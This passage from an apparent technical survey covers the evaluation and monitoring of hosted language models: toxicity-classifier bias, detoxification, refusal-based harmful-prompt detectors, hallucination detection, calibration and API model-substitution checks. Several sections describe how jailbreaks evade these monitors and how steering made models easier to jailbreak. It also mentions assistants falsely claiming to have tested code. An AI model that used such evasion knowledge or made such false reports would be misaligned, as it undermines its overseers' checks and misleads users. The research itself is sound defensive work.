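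For each setting, the team then chose 300 continuations, oversampling those with high scores, and had at least three people rate each one. On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic scores. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification they considered most of them non-toxic. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2 percent of the outputs scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering scores further might remove mostly harmless text.

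The raters also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in judgement. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

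The human evaluation of DExperts was smaller. Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with four other systems on 120 prompts, sampling two pairs of continuations per prompt for each system. Three crowdworkers judged each of the 960 comparisons. Only 240 comparisons involved unsteered GPT-2, so the 10 percent margin in favour of DExperts is about 24 comparisons.

Steering lowered the share of toxic continuations by only 2.4 percentage points, according to the rough estimate given earlier, so the raters must often have preferred the steered text when neither continuation would have counted as toxic. Read this way, the human evaluation supports the automatic one.

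*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), a recent replication, adds less evidence than its title suggests. The researchers ran DExperts on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, with one continuation per prompt and no human raters. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 4.2 percent to zero. On ToxiGen prompts, which express hatred without slurs, Perspective scored 1.5 percent of the steered continuations as toxic. The researchers call this a robustness gap, but they report no result for unsteered GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so the size of the reduction there is unknown. Perspective also tends to miss implied hatred, so the true share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen may be higher.

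The results on newer open models given earlier also rely on automatic scorers, so they don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

### When similar classifiers steer and grade

A method can lower a toxicity score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of a model's answers, of which 70 are abusive and 30 are harmless but mention gay people. A method that stops the model from mentioning gay people cuts the flagged answers by 30 percent without removing any abuse. A second classifier with the same bias would also show a drop.

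Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop across the field, where researchers use Perspective scores to label training data, to filter it and to evaluate the results. They count DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels, which overstates the connection, since Liu and colleagues used comments labelled by people. But those comments came from a Jigsaw competition, and the results were graded by Perspective, which is Jigsaw's own scorer, so a method that had learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity had an advantage in that test.

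TIDE's evaluation is more directly circular, and most of its lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large disappeared when Detoxify scored the text. Even Detoxify is not a fully independent check, because it was trained on Jigsaw's comments. Welbl and colleagues were more careful. They filtered outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective wouldn't both select and grade the text, and they added human ratings.

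### Text by and about minority groups

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether detoxification affects all users equally. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten outputs. For the first three, they measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting such writing.

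PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong GeDi steering. The latter ratio exaggerates how much worse the model's own writing becomes, because perplexity can rise enormously when a method pushes a few ordinary words close to zero probability.

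In the human test, which is more informative, crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2 on 50 African-American English prompts and 50 White-aligned English prompts. Three people judged each pair. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were consistently worse on the African-American English prompts, where all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often on those prompts as on the White-aligned ones.

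The researchers trace the problem to the labelled comments. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so toxic comments often name those groups. A classifier or anti-expert trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Current hosted models may handle both much better than GPT-2 did, but a developer who adds a filter trained on the same comments brings the bias back.

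Automatic scores can also show a gap between dialects that people don't see. Welbl and colleagues prompted their model with tweets in both dialects, before and after the heaviest filtering of its training data.

| | African-American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity probability, before | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, after | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, before | 0.11 | 0.10 |
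| Average human rating, after | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human ratings show no clear difference between the dialects. They come from only 100 samples per setting and average over single continuations, so they can't rule out a difference in the worst cases.

Perplexity is a poor way to detect this sort of harm from an output filter. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the average negative logprob per token by at most

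−log(ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. Imagine a filter that rejects 99 of every 100 texts about female actors. For a 100-token text, the limit is 4.6 / 100, or 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5 percent. A developer who looked only at perplexity could miss that the topic had almost vanished.

### From 20 tokens to chat models and agents

Most of these tests use 20-token continuations, about 15 words, from base models. Welbl and colleagues found that text this short often gives too little context to judge toxicity, and that cutting it off mid-word can leave what looks like an obscenity. The automatic scores agreed better with human judgments when the samples were longer.

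Chat models are less toxic to begin with. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluations, describes a study in which models trained to follow instructions and human preferences wrote less toxic text than baseline models. Their failures depend more on what users ask. Surana and colleagues cite a dataset of 2,546 prompts taken from over a million real conversations with 25 language models. These prompts drew out more toxic text than similarly toxic prompts from ToxiGen.

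The larger problem is that many serious harms involve no toxic language. Polite instructions for making a poison would score close to zero, as would an assistant's false claim to have tested code or an agent's command to overwrite a project's shared history. Conversely, a harmless answer that explains a slur to a content moderator may score high. Some harms appear only across many answers. For example, an assistant can recommend men for jobs slightly more often than equally qualified women while every answer is polite.

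Steering against toxicity gives little protection from these harms. The DExperts expert and anti-expert would probably give similar probabilities to the next word of a chemical procedure, so steering would barely change the hosted model's next-word probabilities. Training a model to refuse can reduce several harms together, but a toxicity score doesn't measure whether it has.

### What a better test would measure

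A useful test would collect complete answers from the product as users will receive it, with its system prompt, filters and tools in place, and have people rate them without knowing which version produced them. The rating instructions in *CausalDetox* (2026) describe a blind rating of 60 outputs, shown in random order and rated separately for toxicity and fluency. Sixty outputs are enough to compare general quality but too few to measure rare abuse. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of abusive answers from 4 to 2 percent, a test needs about 1,140 answers from each version.

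Testers can save some of that work as Welbl and colleagues did, by giving raters extra high-scoring answers and correcting for this in the averages. They also need a random sample of low-scoring answers, or they will miss whatever the classifier misses. The raters should include speakers of the dialects and members of the groups concerned, and the results should show where raters disagree. Reading abusive text is unpleasant, so Welbl and colleagues let raters switch to other tasks or stop.

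A test of dialect coverage should include the same requests in several dialects and with different groups named. If the product answers "my boyfriend and I are fighting" helpfully for a woman but refuses or changes the subject for a man, the product has a fault even if both answers score zero for toxicity.

Evaluators should also test each version on ordinary tasks and on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Suppose a filter prevents three harmful answers per 1,000 requests but also blocks 30 legitimate requests. That is probably worthwhile if the harmful answers are working weapon instructions, but probably not if they are mild insults. A single combined safety score would not show this tradeoff.

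Long interactions need their own tests, because a user can lead a model towards a harmful answer in small steps. The chance of a failure also grows with the number of turns. If each turn has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure, a 50-turn conversation has a 39 percent chance of at least one. For an agent, testers should examine the files, messages and accounts it changed, and compare its final report with what it did.

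## What do output probabilities reveal about a request, an answer or the model being served?

A toxicity scorer judges text that a model has already written. The model's output probabilities provide further evidence, some of it before the answer begins.

### Flagging a harmful request from the first token

A model with safety training may give "Sorry" or "Cannot" an unusually high probability as the first word of its response to a harmful request, even when it goes on to comply. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses these first-word probabilities to build a detector called MULI.

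The first detectors were toy versions for Llama 2, tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One type sampled answers and counted how many opened with a refusal phrase. The other read the logit of a single token in the first position of the answer, without generating any text.

| Toy detector | Accuracy | Harmful prompts caught at 10% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
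| 1 sampled answer | 78.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 sampled answers | 80.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 30% | 9% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 47% | 31% |

Counting refusals fails when at most 1 percent of harmless prompts may be flagged, apparently because Llama 2 refuses a few harmless prompts in all 100 samples. No harmful prompt can score higher than that, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those harmless prompts catches no harmful ones. Scores based on logits have no such maximum. These figures are rough, though, because with only 100 harmless prompts, a 1 percent limit allows a single mistake.

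The full detector uses the first-position probability pᵢ of every token in the vocabulary. It converts each to log odds, xᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), rescales them to a common mean and spread, and computes

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

Logistic regression fits the weights wᵢ and the constant b to prompts that people have labelled, with a penalty that pushes most weights close to zero. Hu and colleagues trained it on 5,082 real user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, 384 of them harmful. "Cannot" and "Unable" had some of the largest weights.

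The table shows the share of harmful prompts each detector caught. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a second collection of user prompts, and the researchers trained a separate version of MULI for it.

| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% false alarms | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MULI on Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 42.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama Guard | 49.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39.0% | 6.1% | 63.7% |

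The 0.1 percent column matters most in practice because harmful requests are rare, but it is also the least precise. ToxicChat's test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, so the threshold depends on the four or five that score highest.

MULI also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection as the test. When Hu and colleagues trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead, it caught 33.4 percent of ToxicChat's harmful prompts at a 0.1 percent false alarm rate, still far more than the competing detectors. When trained on ToxicChat and tested on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 31.3 percent, about half as many as OpenAI's service. On a third dataset, both versions of MULI caught about 25 percent, and both competing detectors caught about 15 percent. MULI's lead therefore seems real, but smaller than the main result suggests.

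The signal depends on safety training. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a detector built on Llama 3 8B caught 28.7 percent of ToxicChat's harmful prompts, while one built on GPT-2, which has no safety training, caught 9.4 percent. MULI tended to miss very long prompts with a little harmful content, and some inconspicuous jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues didn't test MULI against attackers who knew about it, and a jailbreak that removed the model's tendency to refuse would presumably also remove the signal.

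### With 20 logprobs, or with none

MULI caught 42.5 percent with either logprobs or log odds, but only 0.3 percent with plain probabilities. If a refusal word's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the absolute change is tiny, but the logprob rises by 4.6.

A short list of tokens is a bigger obstacle, and Hu and colleagues didn't test one. In the simulated API described earlier, the top 20 tokens included only 2 to 3 percent of the refusal tokens. For the rest, the API's output shows only that each is no more likely than the twentieth token. A detector with 20 logprobs would probably still catch requests that the model nearly refused, but it would miss many that the model complied with while showing little sign of refusal, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

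Sampled text reveals less than output probabilities do. If a prompt has a 0.001 chance of being refused, 100 samples will include a refusal less than 10 percent of the time, so they can't reliably distinguish that prompt from one with a 0.00001 chance.

Because MULI needs only the request, a developer can avoid both limits by running it on a small open model instead of getting probabilities from the hosted model. This adds a little compute, since the small model processes the request once and generates no text. The small model then serves as another guardrail model, but it detects the requests it tends to refuse itself, which may differ from those the hosted model would refuse.

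### Measuring doubt about an answer

A language model can also write false statements in fluent prose. The simplest warning sign is a low average logprob over the tokens of an answer, but this mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so each version looks doubtful although all three mean the same thing.

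Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure only the uncertainty about meaning. Their program samples ten answers to a question. A language model then checks pairs of answers, and two go into the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is

−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of meaning C, and the sum covers all the groups. With output probabilities, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Without them, it uses the share of sampled answers in the group, so the method works with text alone.

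Suppose ten answers about when a bridge opened include seven that mean 1932, two that mean 1930 and one that means 1934. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80

The entropy of ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning, would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. If a program grouped the answers by wording instead, ten different phrasings of "1932" would also score 2.30.

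Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer looked more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and a classifier that read the model's final hidden state scored 0.687. The text-only version of semantic entropy did about as well as the one that also used logprobs, so logprobs added little here. Most of the computation goes into sampling ten answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids that by estimating the entropy from hidden states, which hosted APIs don't return.

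Grouping can go wrong, as when one program treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and flagged a correct one. Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

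SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, also needs only text. It draws several more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. In one version, a classifier estimates the chance that each new answer contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average of these estimates. A sentence containing a date that changes from sample to sample would get a high score. The scores show an editor which sentences to check, which is more useful than a single score for a whole page.

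### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Both methods measure disagreement, so neither can detect an error the model makes every time. If the training data contains a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of 0. The methods would also miss a consistent lie or a systematic reasoning error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that vary for arbitrary reasons.

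Within a long answer, an arbitrary error can turn into a consistent one. Once a model has wrongly written that a scientist worked in Vienna, every sample of the text that follows may build on that claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Average semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. Asking about each claim in a new conversation, without the earlier text, might restore some of the disagreement between samples.

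### How training distorts confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. If only 70 of 100 such answers are right, the calibration error is 0.2.

Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how later training makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. One explanation is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews another, that training on human preferences concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of alternatives that may be correct.

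Training that rewards only correct answers pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, even when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the evidence makes A right 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. A model that chooses A and B with those probabilities is calibrated, but it is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. A model that always chooses A is right 60 percent of the time, so it receives more reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-8B. During such training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

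A developer with labelled examples can correct for general overconfidence, for instance by dividing the logits by a fitted number. This correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same confidence. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), standard measures of token confidence stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right.

Another option, which needs no logprobs, is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. Some studies of models trained to follow instructions have found these statements better calibrated than token probabilities, but they too tend to be overconfident.

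### Doubts settled before the visible answer

As the formula given earlier shows, the logprob of an answer carries little information about doubts the model has already resolved in its reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports encountering this problem during a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

In some tests for *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the researchers tried to measure a model's doubt before it disappeared. They stopped the reasoning at 95 percent of its length, asked for the current answer and read the probabilities of the options. A customer can do this only if they can interrupt the reasoning.

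*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that scores based on the whole written solution to a maths problem were better calibrated than scores based on the final answer alone, though the difference was uncertain in some settings. Small differences between correct and incorrect solutions added up over many steps. The method needs only the logprob of each token the model wrote. Hidden reasoning comes without logprobs, so a developer using GPT-6.1 Terra can turn reasoning off and ask the model to write out its steps instead.

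When the model's reasoning is hidden, the practical alternative is to repeat the whole request. Suppose ten calls each give their final letter a probability close to 1, but six answer B and four answer C. Each answer looks nearly certain from its logprobs, but the semantic entropy across the ten is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. At the 12.5 cents per answer used earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, this check costs $1.25.

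### Is the API serving the advertised model?

A company that hosts an open-weight model may save money by serving a quantised version, which stores the weights with less precision. A reseller may pass requests to a cheaper model. Customers could detect many such changes from complete logprobs, partly by using the signature that follows from the rank argument, but most customers see only text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They define the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the API returns plain text. The test then computes

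distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a trusted model answers with one word, "cat" or "dog", equally often, and the API always answers "cat". The three averages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. If the API also chose each word half the time, the distance would be 0. To allow for chance, a program can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and check whether the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones.

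The test detected a typical case of quantisation or watermarking 77.4 percent of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 Llama endpoints (separate model addresses in an API) from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost no more than $1. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from Meta's version more than an entirely different model would have.

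*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, reports that the test caught quantisation of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time and that differences in serving software could produce false results. The paper also considers a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. The expected distance is then proportional to the square of the share replaced, so replacing 10 percent of requests leaves only 1 percent of the signal that full substitution would produce.

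Later tests use more specific evidence. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares one API answer per prompt with about 100 from a local copy of the model, which needs fewer API calls but requires the model's weights. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 model substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of endpoints serving the advertised model, though that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17 percent. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses.

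Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them. A fingerprinting program matched the answers from 11 of 24 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was a downgrade. In a controlled trial with known models, the fingerprinting program wrongly flagged 3 percent of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5 percent of substitutions, compared with 4.7 percent and 18.7 percent for Model Equality Testing.

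### Noticing a change from one token

A provider can also change a model after a customer has started using it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token with its top logprobs. Identical requests return slightly different values, partly because the provider processes them together with other customers' requests. The program therefore averages about ten old and ten new readings for each of the m listed tokens and computes

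S = (1/m) Σᵢ |old averageᵢ − new averageᵢ|

If a token is missing from one list, the program fills in the lowest logprob on that list. This simple test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, because each step changes many weights and so affects even the reply to "x".

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with text alone. Its method, B3IT, looks for one-token prompts whose two most likely replies are tied. At a temperature near zero, the model picks between tied replies at random, but a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. At temperature 0.001, a gap of 0.01 between the two logits makes one reply about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the other. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but rounding makes them common enough to find on 78 percent of the 131 endpoints tested.

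Each check sends five such prompts three times each. Even if the model hasn't changed, a given prompt gets the same reply all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts do so in only about 1 in 1,000.

The costs in the table are at GPT-4.1 prices and are derived from the two papers' yearly figures. The detection score is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. The papers used different sets of models and changes, so small differences in the scores mean little.

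| Test | What it reads | Detection score | Cost of 1,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | Top logprobs of one token | 0.92 | $0.16 |
| B3IT | One token of text | 0.90 | $0.25 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature zero | Longer text | 0.88 | $8 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 1 | Longer text | 0.67 | $170 |
| 100 algebra questions | Short answers | 0.88 | $380 |

Logprobs are therefore much cheaper than ordinary text samples but only slightly cheaper than well-chosen one-token prompts. That comparison assumes an API that accepts temperature zero and shows the model's first token. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and it can't run as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons and rejects a custom temperature. Model Equality Testing would still work on such a model but would cost much more. A check using 250 answers of 50 tokens,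 each after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, costs about $26 at Claude Fable 5.1's prices.

Both teams found changes in commercial services. Logprob tracking ran on 189 endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers the researchers contacted would not give details, although one, Nebius, said it regularly made changes. B3IT flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one case, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

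### What a change does to an old safety test

An auditor who sends 3,000 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on such requests is below about 0.1 percent, but only for the system that answered them. If the provider then quantises the model or edits its system prompt, that bound no longer applies.

Changing a model for one purpose can have other effects. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia text also changed. When Hu and colleagues built their detector MULI on a quantised Llama 2 7B, it caught 18.2 percent of harmful prompts at a 0.1 percent false alarm rate, down from 43.9 percent. Outputs can also change by accident. In 2025, serving bugs at Anthropic affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

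Zhang and colleagues measured how much safety results differ between endpoints sold under the same name. They attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with a jailbreak that scrambles the request's text, and a judge model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The official API scored 0.90 and three resellers' "shadow APIs" scored about 0.67, so an auditor who used a reseller would have underestimated the danger. With another model and attack, the official API scored lower, at 0.01 against 0.05 for one shadow API. The fingerprinting program had identified all three Gemini 2.5 Flash shadow endpoints as genuine, so an endpoint that is correctly identified may still differ from the official one in safety behaviour.

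Logprob tracking found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random, 58 percent of endpoints would change at least once within a year of a safety test. The true share is probably lower, because some endpoints changed repeatedly.

An alarm gives an auditor a reason to repeat the expensive safety test, but it doesn't show whether the change affects safety, since new hardware can also trigger it. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a harmless probe like "x" may not detect a new threshold in the provider's misuse classifier. To detect that kind of change, an auditor also needs to resend a fixed set of harmful and borderline requests and compare how often the system refuses them.

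## What is lost without hidden states, and how could outsiders be given more?

The methods so far use what a customer sends to a hosted model and what the model returns. The provider's staff can also read the hidden states at every layer and change them while the model runs. For some purposes this adds little, because an outsider with complete logits can already work out the last hidden state, but nothing an API returns can replace the earlier layers.

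### What complete logits could replace

SASA, a detoxification method, shows where the line falls. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. They ran about two million rated comments from a Jigsaw collection through the model they wanted to steer, and recorded the last hidden state at the end of each comment. They then averaged the states of the comments rated entirely harmless (μ₊) and of all the others (μ₋). The direction that separates the two groups is

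w = ½ Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ describes how the states vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse plays down directions in which comments differ for unrelated reasons, such as their topic. A hidden state h then gets the score

m = w · (h − b) / ‖w‖

where b is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means the text lies on the harmless side.

At each step, the program tries the likely next tokens and scores the hidden state that each one leads to. A softmax turns these scores into weights π that add up to 1, and the program samples from softmax(z + βπ), where z is the ordinary logits and β is the steering strength. In one example, a hostile prompt ended with "I wish you", and the probability of "die" as the next word fell from 0.03 to 0.003.

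The table compares SASA with RAD, which gets its scores from a separate reward model. The figures are average maximum toxicity, with perplexity in brackets where Ko and colleagues give it. AttaQ is a set of questions written to provoke harmful answers.

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | RAD | SASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic prompts | 0.323 (5.1) | 0.143 (6.4) | 0.101 (7.6) |
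| Llama 2 7B, provoking prompts | 0.870 (5.3) | 0.481 (7.3) | 0.426 (7.2) |
| Llama 2 7B, AttaQ | 0.468 | 0.264 (10.5) | 0.142 (6.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, provoking prompts | 0.727 | 0.408 (7.4) | 0.283 (7.4) |

SASA did better than RAD on the harder prompts, especially with the model that had already had safety training. RAD was arguably better on the non-toxic prompts, where a weaker SASA setting matched its toxicity (0.146) but had a higher perplexity (7.3 against 6.4). SASA was faster on Llama 2, taking 3.1 hours to RAD's 5.6 (unsteered generation took 2.9), but RAD ran without the caching that normally speeds it up. The toxicity scores may favor SASA, because its classifier was trained on Jigsaw's comments and the scores came from Jigsaw's Perspective.

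A developer with complete logits could run SASA without seeing the hidden states. As explained earlier, they can recover the last hidden state in unknown coordinates, where a linear classifier like SASA's works just as well. Only the length ‖w‖ changes, and one adjustable constant can correct for that. However, the API would have to return complete logits and accept prefill, and with 20 candidates per step, a 500-token answer would take about 10,000 calls.

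Changing the last hidden state is also possible from outside, in principle. If the provider adds a fixed vector v to it, the logits become

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

The second term is the same at every step, so this kind of steering is a logit bias over the whole vocabulary. Like any fixed bias, it can't respond to context. An outsider can't imitate steering with a vector added at an earlier layer, because the later layers process that vector together with the text, and its effect on the logits can change from one sentence to the next.

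### How well does steering the earlier layers work?

Steering works less well than one might expect. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the *AxBench* benchmark to compare steering methods with plain instructions. They tried to make two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, bring each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on one scores zero.

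The table also gives results for a second task, detecting texts that contain a concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | What it uses | Steering | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Text | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Weights | 0.615 | — |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on examples | Hidden states | 0.543 | 0.938 |
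| Difference between average states | Hidden states | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Text | — | 0.914 |

Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, and its lead grew with model size. ReFT-r1 came fairly close on the 2B model, but on the 9B model prompting scored 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.63.

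The sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into thousands of separate features, may be underrated. Other software then labels these features with the concepts they seem to represent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features by matching them with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, had put on their posts. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, the features steered about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

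AxBench favours prompting in one respect that matters for safety, because it didn't test attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, as jailbreaks do. Steering hidden states with a vector doesn't depend on the model following a written instruction, so it would be reasonable to hope that it holds up better under attack.

Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested something close to this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, and the results were bad. They used five hidden-state methods to make four models less likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They also trained each method on examples of harmful requests that the model should still refuse. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard 2 counted as safe. "With jailbreak" means the same requests preceded by one of 25 jailbreak texts, and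 the ranges cover the five methods.

| Model | Plain request, before | Plain, after | With jailbreak, before | With jailbreak, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.50 |

The steered models mostly still refused plain harmful requests, but every one of them became easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the hidden states. Adding jailbreak text to a harmful request moves its hidden state towards the region where harmless requests lie, so a vector that makes the model more compliant in that region also helps the attacker.

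All five methods pushed the models to comply more often, so the comparison doesn't show that steering towards caution has the same effect. It also didn't include an instruction to refuse less, which might have weakened the models just as much.

By contrast, *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains small networks to recognise unsafe hidden states and intervenes only when the current state crosses into the unsafe region. It then makes the smallest change to the state that satisfies a rule for moving it back. The paper reports that ten kinds of attack succeeded much less often on four model families, with little loss of general ability. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the networks have learned the right boundary, and Goyal and Daumé's finding shows how that could fail. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model could also keep the hidden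 state on the safe side of the boundary.

So a developer who can't steer hidden states is probably not missing a much better way to control tone or topic. The loss is greater for resistance to attack, where the best hidden-state methods look promising, though careless ones make resistance worse.

### Reading hidden states or reading text

In AxBench, hidden states did best at detection, but only by a small margin. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, scored 0.940, compared with 0.929 for a language model that read the text and 0.914 for counting words. A language model wrote the test texts, and its phrasing probably revealed many of the answers, so the benchmark may be too easy to separate good detectors from very good ones.

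The clearer advantage of hidden states is that a probe needs far less computation than a second model reading the same text. Gemma 2 9B has hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so a probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while a second model of the same size needs about nine billion. This is why Anthropic could use probes to screen all of its traffic so cheaply in the system described earlier. A customer who has to pay for a second model will check less text, or use a smaller and worse model.

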